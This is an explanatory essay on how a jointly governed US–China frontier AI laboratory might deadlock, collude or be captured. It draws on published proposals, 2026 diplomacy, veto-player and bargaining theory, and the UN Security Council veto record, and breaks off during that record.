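# Joint US–China control of a shared AI laboratory: deadlock, collusion and capture

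## What a joint US–China AI laboratory would be, and who has proposed one

A joint US–China AI laboratory would be a research institution that the US and Chinese governments own and govern together to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. No such laboratory exists, and neither government has publicly proposed one. The idea comes from academics and AI safety advocates, most of whom see it as a way out of a race between the two countries. In some versions the laboratory would compete with other laboratories and try to stay ahead of them, while in other versions it would be the only place in the world allowed to do the most advanced work.

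Much of the debate over a joint US–China AI laboratory is about whether the two governments would ever agree to it, and less is about how it would work once it existed. With two equal owners, the laboratory would have no third member to break a tie. Together, the owners would be strong enough to impose their terms on everyone else. They may also not stay equal after signing, since technical knowledge moves fast.

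### Models, weights and computing power

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding text, images and other data through a very large network of simple mathematical units, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network step by step until its outputs are close to what the developers want. Those numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. General capability means that the same model can write software, read a contract, help to design a drug or look for weaknesses in another country's computer networks.

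*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) builds its proposal on the fact that AI models are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use does not interfere with another's. Training a frontier model is expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Easy copying also makes models hard to guard. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the entire training effort, and the owner may not notice because the original file is still in place.

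Training compute is the computing power that developers use to build a model, typically many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the model afterwards, and each additional copy requires more of it. A chip serving an American user cannot serve a Chinese user at the same moment, so two countries could hold identical weights and still differ greatly in what they can do with them. Goldstein and Salib imagine a country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's inference compute, which can therefore run one ten-thousandth as many copies of the model. If the rival can put a million AI engineers to work at once, that country can put a hundred to work.

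American policy towards China reflects this by concentrating on chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which the American chip company Nvidia ranks in its second tier.

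### Why each side fears the other's lead

Many people in both countries expect AI to become the most important military and economic technology. Goldstein and Salib write that, if this expectation is correct, the winner of a race could gain unchallengeable military dominance, and the loser might face annihilation if a war broke out. Even before anyone has won, a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Some commentators think a trailing country could use limited force to disable its rival's AI without starting a full war, but others dispute this.

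A race also gives each side an incentive to cut back on safety, because time and money that a laboratory spends checking whether a new system will behave as intended are not spent on catching up. Cai Cuihong, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the wider pattern as a paradox in which the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. The newsletter report *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected her view and those of several colleagues in May 2026.

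Officials have the same fear but favour the opposite policy. AsiaOne reported that Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If both governments think this way, they cannot both feel safe, because only one can be ahead.

### The Goldstein–Salib proposal

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the most direct case for a jointly owned laboratory in an April 2025 article in the online magazine *Lawfare*. They want both countries to obtain transformative AI at the same time, by which they mean systems powerful enough to guarantee military and economic dominance to a country that held them alone. They argue that the present balance of power would survive if both countries had it.

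Goldstein and Salib first consider disarmament, as the history of nuclear weapons would suggest. In the New START treaty, the United States and Russia agreed to limits that included halving the number of strategic missile launchers. Goldstein and Salib think such agreements are possible because weapons compete with other goods for the same resources, so a government that builds fewer missiles has more to spend on housing and schools. AI offers no such saving, because the same model that has military uses could also speed up science and cure diseases. They expect these civilian uses to matter more than the military ones. A country that gave up frontier AI would also give up the wealth it could create, so they conclude that disarmament is a "nonstarter".

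This reasoning is a strong argument against banning all AI, which few people want, but a weaker one against limiting only the most capable systems. Under such a limit, both countries would keep their existing models and the chips to run them. The loss would depend on how much of AI's benefit only the forbidden systems could deliver, which Goldstein and Salib do not estimate. Advocates of a halt, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the loss is worth accepting. The institute, a Californian nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that would give a central role to a two-member council.

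After setting aside both racing and disarmament, Goldstein and Salib consider sharing models. Copying a model costs nothing, and a country that has fallen behind can catch up at once if the leader hands over its weights. But neither government could trust the other's promise to share every frontier model, because either might build a better one in secret and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory, which must be the best in the world. As long as it is, each government knows that the models it receives are at the frontier, because it helped to make them. It is unclear whether the laboratory would remain the best if one government were determined to cheat.

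Most of the laboratory's features follow from that condition. It would begin as a merger of a leading American company and a leading Chinese one, including their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. The authors' example is a merger of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its openly published models, which they call "OpenSeek". The laboratory would recruit the best researchers from both countries by offering the highest pay and the most resources. Silicon Valley companies worry about employees letting ideas slip at parties, but the authors argue that such leaks would do good in a joint laboratory, because both countries are meant to advance together and each researcher's ideas add to a common stock.

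The two governments would put their AI investments into the project and support it with favourable regulation, so that it could quickly build up the world's largest stock of computing power. Goldstein and Salib add that frontier development is becoming so expensive that it might eventually need government investment anyway.

The laboratory would then train one base model, the general-purpose system produced by the longest and most expensive stage of training. The staff would make two versions of it by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adjusts how a model behaves. One version would suit American politics and values, and the other Chinese ones. This would avoid the most obvious disputes, such as what a chatbot may tell its users about Taiwan. The two governments would still have to agree on everything that comes before fine-tuning, including what data to use, how large a model to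 train and how much evidence of safety to require before running it.

Finally, the two countries would split inference compute about equally. Goldstein and Salib call this perhaps the most ambitious feature, and it fits least well with the rest of their argument. A country can share weights without giving anything up, but sharing chips leaves it with fewer. If one country had five units of computing power for running models and the other had one, an equal split would require the first country to give up two of its five. The United States, which spent November 2026 closing routes by which Chinese companies obtain chips, would have to reverse that policy and go much further. The planners could not drop this feature and keep the others, because two countries with the same model could then end up as unequal as the million engineers and the hundred.

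Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would have "global competitors" rather than a monopoly, and its safety value depends on outpacing them. It would distribute its models through two streams, one American and one Chinese, but Goldstein and Salib do not discuss how anyone else would get them. Nor do they explain what would happen if the two owners disagreed. Their article contains no voting rule, no procedure for appointing a director and no terms on which a partner might leave, which is understandable in a short essay in favour of an idea.

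### A worldwide monopoly instead

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more sweeping proposal in 2023, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on such work elsewhere. The members would also fund the consortium jointly, keep it highly secure and share the benefits fairly. Companies could still build narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

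Goldstein and Salib worry chiefly about what one superpower would do to the other with a lead in AI, and treat loss of human control over AI as a further danger that cooperation would help with. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis focus on loss of control. A monopoly suits their purpose better, because a laboratory without competitors has no reason to hurry. It also makes the laboratory's governance matter far more, because people who distrusted MAGIC could not lawfully turn to another laboratory, as they could with OpenSeek.

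The United States and China might champion a consortium of this kind, since no moratorium would work without them, but it would include other countries too. How much influence those countries had would depend on the voting rules, which the paper does not specify. The paper describes a goal the world might aim for and does not address political feasibility or the detailed rules for enforcing a ban. Later proposals describe how such an institution would work in more detail, notably the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, which is modeled on an international satellite consortium of the 1960s.

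Chinese specialists who write on cooperation with the United States have mostly wanted something smaller than a joint laboratory. *China-US launch AI dialogue* gathered experts' views around the May 2026 summit, and none of them called for one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow work on risks that both countries clearly share, such as technical exchanges on evaluating models for safety, or exercises in which each side rehearses an AI emergency. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to extend an existing understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and make it more operationally detailed. Cai Cuihong set two conditions, that China not be given a passive place in a system of technology reviews defined by Washington alone, and that AI governance not become a closed club of a few technological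 powers. The second condition would count against a laboratory owned only by the United States and China, even if they worked well together.

Her view is in some tension with that of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy institute in Beijing. Its essay from the same week argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to bring the world to an effective framework. That is a case for the two countries to lead, which is well short of common ownership.

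### Where diplomacy stands

The two governments have been discussing much more modest things than a joint laboratory. They held one round of talks on AI in May 2024 and later that year agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then went two years without formally discussing AI risks. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, and Bessent said its purpose was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. *China-US launch AI dialogue* noted that the Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope.

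The first round of US–China AI talks took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the end of that visit, *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House published matching terms in a fact sheet but called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, and reported that both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua continued to write "AI". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a set of talks about AI and involves no plan to build anything.

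The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it is still rather vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats.

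Expectations for November were a little higher. In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent promised that the dialogue in Shenzhen would share methods for testing models and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. Trump told an American broadcaster that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) added that they had not discussed what the minimum was.

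The Chinese account was less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times, but Xinhua reported no agreement on military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reported them, mentioned any exchange of testing methods. The dispute over AI chips and export controls continued, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

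### Would either government join?

Many readers will think a joint laboratory is hopeless, and much of what happened in 2026 supports that view. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the September dialogue but warned in the same statement that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An official who sees an international regulator as a threat is unlikely to accept a Chinese co-owner for the country's best laboratory. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance.

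Besides overcoming distrust, a merged laboratory would have to let researchers from each country handle the weights and learn the training methods, which companies and governments now guard from one another. Losing the methods may matter more, because a copy of the weights gives its holder one model that will soon be out of date, while knowing how to train it helps its holder build the next one. A government also cannot take that knowledge back. If the partnership broke up after three years, each side would keep what its people had learned from the other's, so the country that had more to teach at the start would have given up more.

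Goldstein and Salib say that coordination would be difficult even if both governments came to see the race as foolish. They answer the worry about secrecy as they do the worry about leaks, arguing that secrets are worth keeping from a competitor and that the laboratory exists to end the competition. They see distrust as a reason to join, since the laboratory would address each side's fear of the other. They recall that Ronald Reagan, during a walk at the 1985 Geneva summit, asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries could set aside their differences if aliens invaded the Earth, and that Gorbachev agreed they could. In their view, powerful AI puts Washington and Beijing in much the same position, whether the threat comes from the AI itself or from a rival that gets it first. They argue that by joining, each country would give up only a chance of ruling the world.

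That reply should persuade a government that thinks it may well lose. It is less persuasive to one that expects to win, and the American government talks as if it does. Bessent said in November that China's effort to produce its own AI chips was "probably many years behind". To a government that believes this, an equal partnership looks like a gift to the weaker side. The leading country therefore has the least reason to join, and the laboratory cannot be created without it. Gorbachev's answer committed him to nothing, because it concerned a hypothetical alien invasion.

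The objection will probably hold for the next year or two. It is less reliable beyond that because it depends on how each government sees its own chances, and a narrowing American lead or a serious accident could change that view quickly. After a shock, governments tend to turn to plans that already exist, so this one is worth examining before anybody needs it. If the two powers did create a joint institution, it could fail in any of three ways. Deadlock means that no change can pass because one side or the other vetoes it. Collusion means that the two partners agree to gain at the expense of those outside the agreement. Capture means that one partner gains effective control while the formal rules still provide for shared control.

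## How a rule that both must agree produces deadlock

In a body with two equal members, each can block a decision the other wants, because a majority of two is two. Each therefore has a veto, whether or not the charter mentions one. The drafters of a joint laboratory's charter could remove these vetoes only by letting one government overrule the other or by giving an outsider a casting vote.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis judges how easily a political system can change course by its winset, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the present policy. When the winset is small, only small changes can pass, and when it is empty, the system is deadlocked. The winset tends to shrink when veto players are added or when their preferences move further apart. A council of two can therefore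 be as stuck as the United Nations if its members want very different things.

Tsebelis notes that, strictly, alternatives should be compared with the default outcome, which is what happens if the members fail to agree. Usually this is the policy already in force. He cites a study of 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries, in which the final vote was between the bill and the status quo 73 per cent of the time. But some decisions have a different default. If a budget runs out or a permit lapses, for example, failing to agree changes a great deal.

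### Two partners and a limit on training

Suppose two partners must agree on how much AI training to permit, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (unlimited). The cautious partner's ideal limit is 2 and the bold partner's is 8, and each prefers limits closer to its own ideal. The current limit is 5, and it stays in force unless both agree to change it.

The cautious partner will accept only a lower number and the bold partner only a higher one, so the limit stays at 5, which neither of them likes. Any other starting limit between 2 and 8 would also stay where it is. More meetings would not help, because neither partner is being stubborn or has misunderstood anything.

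Suppose the treaty forbids all training unless the two partners agree, which makes the default 0. The cautious partner's ideal is 2, so it will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from its ideal as 0 is. The bold partner's ideal is 8, so it will accept almost anything. They settle somewhere between 2 and 4, since both prefer 2 to anything lower. If each side instead goes its own way when they fail to agree, the default is 10 and the bold partner has the stronger position. It will not accept anything below 6, while the cautious partner will accept nearly any limit.

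| If they fail to agree | Cautious partner accepts | Bold partner accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit stays at 5 | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| No training (0) | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Each goes its own way (10) | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 8 |

Both partners hold the same veto in all three rows, but it helps the cautious partner when the default is 0 and the bold partner when the default is 10.

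The result within each range depends on who makes the offer. If the default is 0 and the bold partner can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it will propose 4. If the cautious partner has that right, it will propose 2. Tsebelis calls the member with this right the agenda setter, and he notes that the right matters less as the winset, the set of outcomes both partners would accept over the default, shrinks. When the limit is stuck at 5, it doesn't matter who makes the proposals.

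*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), the classic economic treatment of defaults, models an official who wants the largest possible budget and puts one proposal to voters, who must accept it or fall back on a rule fixed by law. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved. In one of the paper's examples, a highway department must demolish an old bridge to build a new one, and voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in poor condition. On the 0–10 scale, raising the default from 0 to 1 lowers the most that the bold partner can obtain from 4 to 3, because refusing is now less bad for the cautious partner.

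Romer and Rosenthal also identified a real case that fits their model. School districts in Oregon could raise a certain sum each year without asking the voters, and the law based that sum on the district's spending in 1916. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a small sum from 1916 will now spend more, because a no vote would leave their schools nearly empty. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the statistical test when they published. Their model also has one proposer and a majority of voters, not two governments with a veto each, so the example of the two partners extends it.

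### What the defaults would be in a laboratory

If the laboratory's owners could not agree, the default outcome would depend on the decision. A disagreement over the next training run would mean no run, while one over a new safety standard would presumably leave the old standard in place. A disagreement over the budget could close the laboratory, and one over the next director could leave the post empty or keep the present director in it, depending on how the drafters had written the clause. Each government would gain from the veto on some of these matters and lose on others, so both would have reason to negotiate hard over clauses that look merely administrative.

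The existing proposals also imply different defaults outside the laboratory. If the owners of Goldstein and Salib's merged company could not agree on the next training run, its competitors would carry on training, and a government that wanted fast progress would lose little by waiting. Under the worldwide monopoly that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed, the same disagreement would stop frontier training altogether. That would suit the more cautious owner, as long as the moratorium held elsewhere. Under either plan, a government that could leave with little loss would have 10 as its real default, whatever the charter provided.

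There might also be more than two veto players. Tsebelis counts the president, the House and the Senate as separate veto players in the United States, and the American share of a laboratory's budget would normally need approval from all three. An extra veto player matters only if its preferences lie outside the range of the others. With a default of 0, a legislature whose ideal was 5 would change nothing, because it would accept every deal the two partners might make. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A legislature whose ideal was 1 would reject anything above 2, which would rule out most of the range in which the partners could have settled.

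### The joint-decision trap

A laboratory would have to make decisions for years, and the German political scientist Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, explains why requiring unanimity does much more harm over a series of decisions than in a single one. He studied two systems in which member governments sat directly in the central body and had to agree unanimously, or nearly so: the joint planning that the West German federal government and the states took on after 1969, and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

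When governments found a joint body, each compares the deal on offer with having no deal, so the deal they sign probably benefits all of them. Scharpf thinks this explains the optimism of the early years. Once the body is running and has become hard to leave, a government that refuses a proposal keeps the existing common policy in force for everyone instead of returning them all to independence. A single government that still likes the old policy can block changes for as long as it wishes. As circumstances change, a policy that suited everyone at the start fits less and less well.

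His main European case is the common agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above those on the world market. Farmers responded by producing huge surpluses, which the Community paid to buy, store and dispose of. West Germany paid more into the Community's budget than it got back, but it had insisted on high prices to protect its own farmers and, like the others, had badly underestimated how fast the costs would grow. By the time the costs were clear, changing the policy required every member's consent. In 1984, with Britain threatening to leave and the policy close to bankruptcy, the members agreed to a modest correction.

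Scharpf describes such systems as doubly vulnerable because their members may fail to agree on joint action and may also have given up the power to act alone. A laboratory with a worldwide monopoly would fit this description closely. If both governments wanted stricter tests of a new model but could not agree on which tests, neither would be free to adopt its own. If the laboratory had competitors, the two governments would have more freedom to act alone, though much of their talent and computing power would be committed to the laboratory.

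The trap is avoidable. Scharpf distinguishes bargaining, in which each government pursues its own interest and demands something in return for its consent, from problem solving, in which the members look for the best way to reach a shared goal. Requiring unanimity does much less harm when the members are solving problems. A sense of shared danger can put governments in a problem-solving mood, and Goldstein and Salib's case for the laboratory relies on something similar when they compare AI to an alien invasion. Scharpf doubts that the mood lasts. While the two sides still have little trust in each other, one can easily mistake an honest disagreement about direction for a betrayal, and retaliation then makes the suspicion worse. If American managers asked for three more months of safety tests, their Chinese colleagues would have to decide whether to believe the reason, knowing that the delay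 might help American companies outside the laboratory.

When governments bargain, disputes about money and status also affect every other decision. A government might block a safety standard it had no objection to until it received more chips. Such trades can sometimes break a deadlock, but Scharpf thinks they work badly when a party would lose sovereignty or when nobody can say how large the loss will be. He also found that the German states, unable to agree on who deserved what, fell back on simple formulas such as equal shares per inhabitant, which were rigid once adopted. The equal split of inference compute in Goldstein and Salib's plan is a rule of this type. It would be comparatively easy to write down but very hard to revise if one country later needed much more computing power than the other.

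### The two-member council in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the most detailed rules for a council of the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (single arithmetic steps, counted over the whole run) and require approval for runs above 10^22, but it would not create a laboratory.

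Article III sets up an Executive Council with the two countries as its initial members. The council would adopt the budget, set overall policy, approve inspections and appoint a Director-General to run a technical body. Every "proactive" decision would need consensus, and either member could also veto what the technical body did. The Director-General could change the training limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

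Scher and colleagues defend the small council as the flexible option because few parties have to consent to a change. Having fewer members does make change easier, but Tsebelis's other factor, the distance between the members, matters just as much, and few pairs of governments are further apart than the US and China.

Deadlock does less damage under the draft than it would in a laboratory, because the draft governs a halt. If Washington and Beijing cannot agree to loosen the ban, it remains, as intended. Medium-sized runs also stay blocked without agreement, because inspectors from both countries must approve each one in writing, at the site, before it starts. This rule is the row of the table with a default of 0. In a laboratory, the same voting rule would let either owner stop the research that the laboratory existed to do.

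Deadlock is a bigger problem when the council has to act. On a plain reading of Article III, approving a short-notice inspection is a proactive decision, so a country under suspicion could veto inspections of its own sites. The Article III text has no rule for carrying an old budget forward, so one member might be able to cut off the technical body's funding by refusing to adopt a new one. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the council may also act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes, which is a strange role for a body whose only members may be the accuser and the accused. The draft does let members act without the council in some cases. Both countries would run their own verification through their intelligence services, and the article on enforcement authorises members to act against a state on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The council would review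 whether any cyber or military action had been necessary and proportionate.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is based on much the same ideas but sets different defaults. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and decides most matters, including inspections, by majority vote. On emergency changes, members would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. If a developer reported a medium-sized run and got no response within thirty days, the run could go ahead unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. Under MIRI's two-member text, the lack of a response would stop the run.

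### Why standing still is not neutral

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less restrictive as developers find ways to get the same capability out of less computation. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study of language models, estimate this gain at a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after one year what used to take 3×10^24, and after three years what used to take 2.7×10^25. According to MIRI's summary, only about thirty models had used more than 10^25 operations by 2025. A developer who stayed within a limit of 10^24 could match the training behind DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4×10^24 operations, in about fifteen months.

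The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and the calculation assumes that they fail. But restrictions on ideas are hard to enforce, and the same voting rule that governs everything else also governs which research is forbidden. The rate is also uncertain, because it is a historical average and a single invention can bring several years' worth of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

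The same drift affects small clusters of chips. The draft allows groups of up to sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the chip speed the draft uses, sixteen H100s running continuously would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of threefold annual gains, they could reach the same capability in about 27 days.

To keep the limit's effect constant, the council would have to cut the limit to a third of its value every year, and each cut would need both votes. The Director-General could make an emergency cut, but after thirty days either member could restore the old limit by withholding consent. Either member could therefore block tightening the ban as well as repealing it.

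On the 0–10 scale, a limit that started at 5 would in practice creep towards 6 and then 7 without a vote to raise it. The bold partner could let this happen by refusing every update, until the real effect passed its own ideal of 8. At 9, both partners would prefer something lower and could agree on a limit between 7 and 8. So a council like this could still act, but only after its less cautious member had also become worried. That may be too late with a technology whose dangerous level nobody can identify in advance. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation they use, but they say nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

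Delay would hurt both owners if the laboratory had competitors. If they argued for a year about the next training run, the laboratory could lose the lead that Goldstein and Salib's plan depends on, even though neither owner had decided to give it up.

### Holding out for a better deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that two governments can keep an agreement more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each has more to lose if the other retaliates. But the same expectation can delay the agreement. The governments must first choose one, and they usually disagree about which. The longer it will last, the more each gains by getting the version it prefers, and so the longer it pays to hold out.

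His model has two stages. In the first, two states each want a different one of two possible deals, and each waits for the other to give in, while both pay the costs of having no agreement. In the second stage they carry out the chosen deal, and each is tempted to cheat. If both deals would hold in the second stage, and the states do not settle at once, the average wait in the first is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

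where x and y are the values of the better and worse deal to the first state, c₁ and c₂ are what each side loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. A small r means that they care almost as much about benefits in ten years as about benefits now.

In Fearon's example, each side gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers and 0 from the other deal, loses 5 a year without an agreement, and has a discount rate r of 10 per cent. The average wait is then one year, with a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that year. The average wait rises to five years if r falls to 2 per cent, or if r stays at 10 per cent and the yearly loss without an agreement falls from 5 to 1. These figures describe the model's slowest solution. In other solutions, one side may give in at the start.

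For a joint laboratory's founding charter, r would be low, because both governments would expect its terms to shape military and economic power for decades. The same would be true of early decisions in the laboratory that were likely to set precedents, such as the first safety threshold. A government that thought it was permanently giving up an advantage would have good reason to wait another few months.

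In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the other is losing by waiting, and the one that loses less holds out longer. Suppose the annual loss is between 1 and 2, again with r at 10 per cent. A state losing 2 a year gives in at once, one losing 1.5 waits about four years, and one losing 1.2 waits about eleven. Waiting is therefore evidence that a state loses little by delay, because one that badly needed the deal would have given in sooner. American officials who describe China's AI chips as years behind are in effect claiming that the United States loses little by waiting. Chinese officials have no reason to take this on trust, and they can test it only by waiting too.

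Fearon acknowledges that his model's main weakness is allowing only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually split the difference. Standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement when each side knows the other's position and can make any offer. When the sides are uncertain about each other, the theory gives no clear answer, and some versions still produce long standoffs. So Fearon's result should apply best to matters that are difficult to divide, such as which country hosts the laboratory or who runs it first. It is less convincing for shares of computing power, which the owners could divide in any proportion. The model would predict a quick deal if both governments came to see an unrestrained race as an immediate danger, because they would then lose more by waiting.

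He also expects little serious bargaining where states doubt that any deal could be enforced. They may sign vague commitments for political reasons, or only discuss how monitoring might work. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That understanding fits this pattern so far, although serious negotiations can begin similarly.

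### The case for requiring both

There are good arguments for unanimity. Scharpf accepts that, when a decision is considered on its own, a proposal everyone supports probably leaves nobody worse off. He also says that a small group of cautious governments might sensibly choose unanimity, even if each would gain from majority voting on some particular question, because none of them can predict which later votes it would lose.

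The stronger argument for requiring both superpowers to agree is that no court or police force could make the United States or China obey a decision it had voted against. Either government would comply only while it suited them, so a written veto would largely formalise a power each already has. A casting vote might end an argument in the council without changing what either country did.

In Fearon's second stage, a deal holds if each side gains more from keeping it than from cheating until the cheating is discovered and then losing the cooperation for good. Suppose that cooperation produces benefits worth 1 a year in total, that undetected cheating is worth 1.5 a year to the cheater, that each side loses 0.5 a year after a breakdown, and that both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If they share the benefits equally, the deal survives as long as cheating is detected within about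 seven years. If one side gets nine-tenths, the other has less to lose by cheating, and detection has to come within about three and a half years. A casting vote that regularly favoured one side would push the laboratory towards the unequal split, so it would need much better inspection than an equal partnership.

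## The record of great-power vetoes: the Security Council, Berlin and Korea

Between 1945 and 1948 the victors of the Second World War set up several bodies that could act only when rival governments agreed. By the end of 1948 most had stopped working, but the United Nations Security Council and a small Berlin office responsible for preventing aircraft collisions continued. None of these bodies had to develop a technology, so they are an imperfect guide to a joint laboratory, but they do show how great powers behave when each can block the other.

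### Who has vetoed what

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and it fails if a permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block it.

The great powers would not have founded the UN without the veto. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, describes in *Living with the Veto* (2026) how the American senator Tom Connally told objectors at the 1945 San Francisco conference that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto. But they would also have to report, he said, that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy.

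The table gives the number of vetoes up to 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). It leaves out two that members cast in private meetings about choosing a Secretary-General.

| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990–April 2026 | Total | Of which on new UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
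| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 232 | 88 | 320 | 60 |

Russia and China have cast at least three more vetoes since then. They jointly vetoed a resolution on Iran in September 2026, and Russia alone vetoed one on Western Sahara in October.

The Soviet Union vetoed often in the Security Council's first twenty years, while the United States never did, mainly because it did not need to. *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) explains that Washington could count on its allies and on a sympathetic majority of the members. Almost a third of all Soviet and Russian vetoes kept countries out of the UN, because most applicants would have enlarged that majority. After nine years, the two camps settled much of the quarrel over membership in December 1955 by admitting sixteen countries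 from both sides in a single package.

Decolonisation then changed the majority. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970 and has used the veto more than any other member since, most often to protect Israel. Britain, France and the United States together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. They vetoed four of those in one meeting on 30 April 1981, according to *Security Council*, the list kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library.

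Governments seem more willing to give up the veto when they expect to win the vote. In September 1947, when the United States could rely on a majority, Secretary of State George Marshall told the General Assembly that Washington would accept the end of the veto on membership and on the peaceful settlement of disputes. It is hard to imagine an American government making that offer after 1970. In a council of two, neither member could rely on a majority, so neither would have Marshall's reason to give up part of its veto.

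Permanent members vetoed ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. They vetoed 37 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them together with China. China cast fifteen vetoes between 2007 and the end of 2025, all jointly with Russia. France and Britain have not cast a veto since December 1989.

### What still got through

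Vetoes have not completely deadlocked the Security Council. By December 2025 it had adopted more than 2,800 resolutions, while vetoes had stopped 264 drafts and amendments, about one for every ten resolutions adopted.

According to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), though, the Council has adopted fewer resolutions every year since 2021, falling from 57 that year to 44 in 2025, the lowest number since 1991. It adopted 61 per cent of the 2025 resolutions unanimously, compared with 84 per cent between 2014 and 2023.

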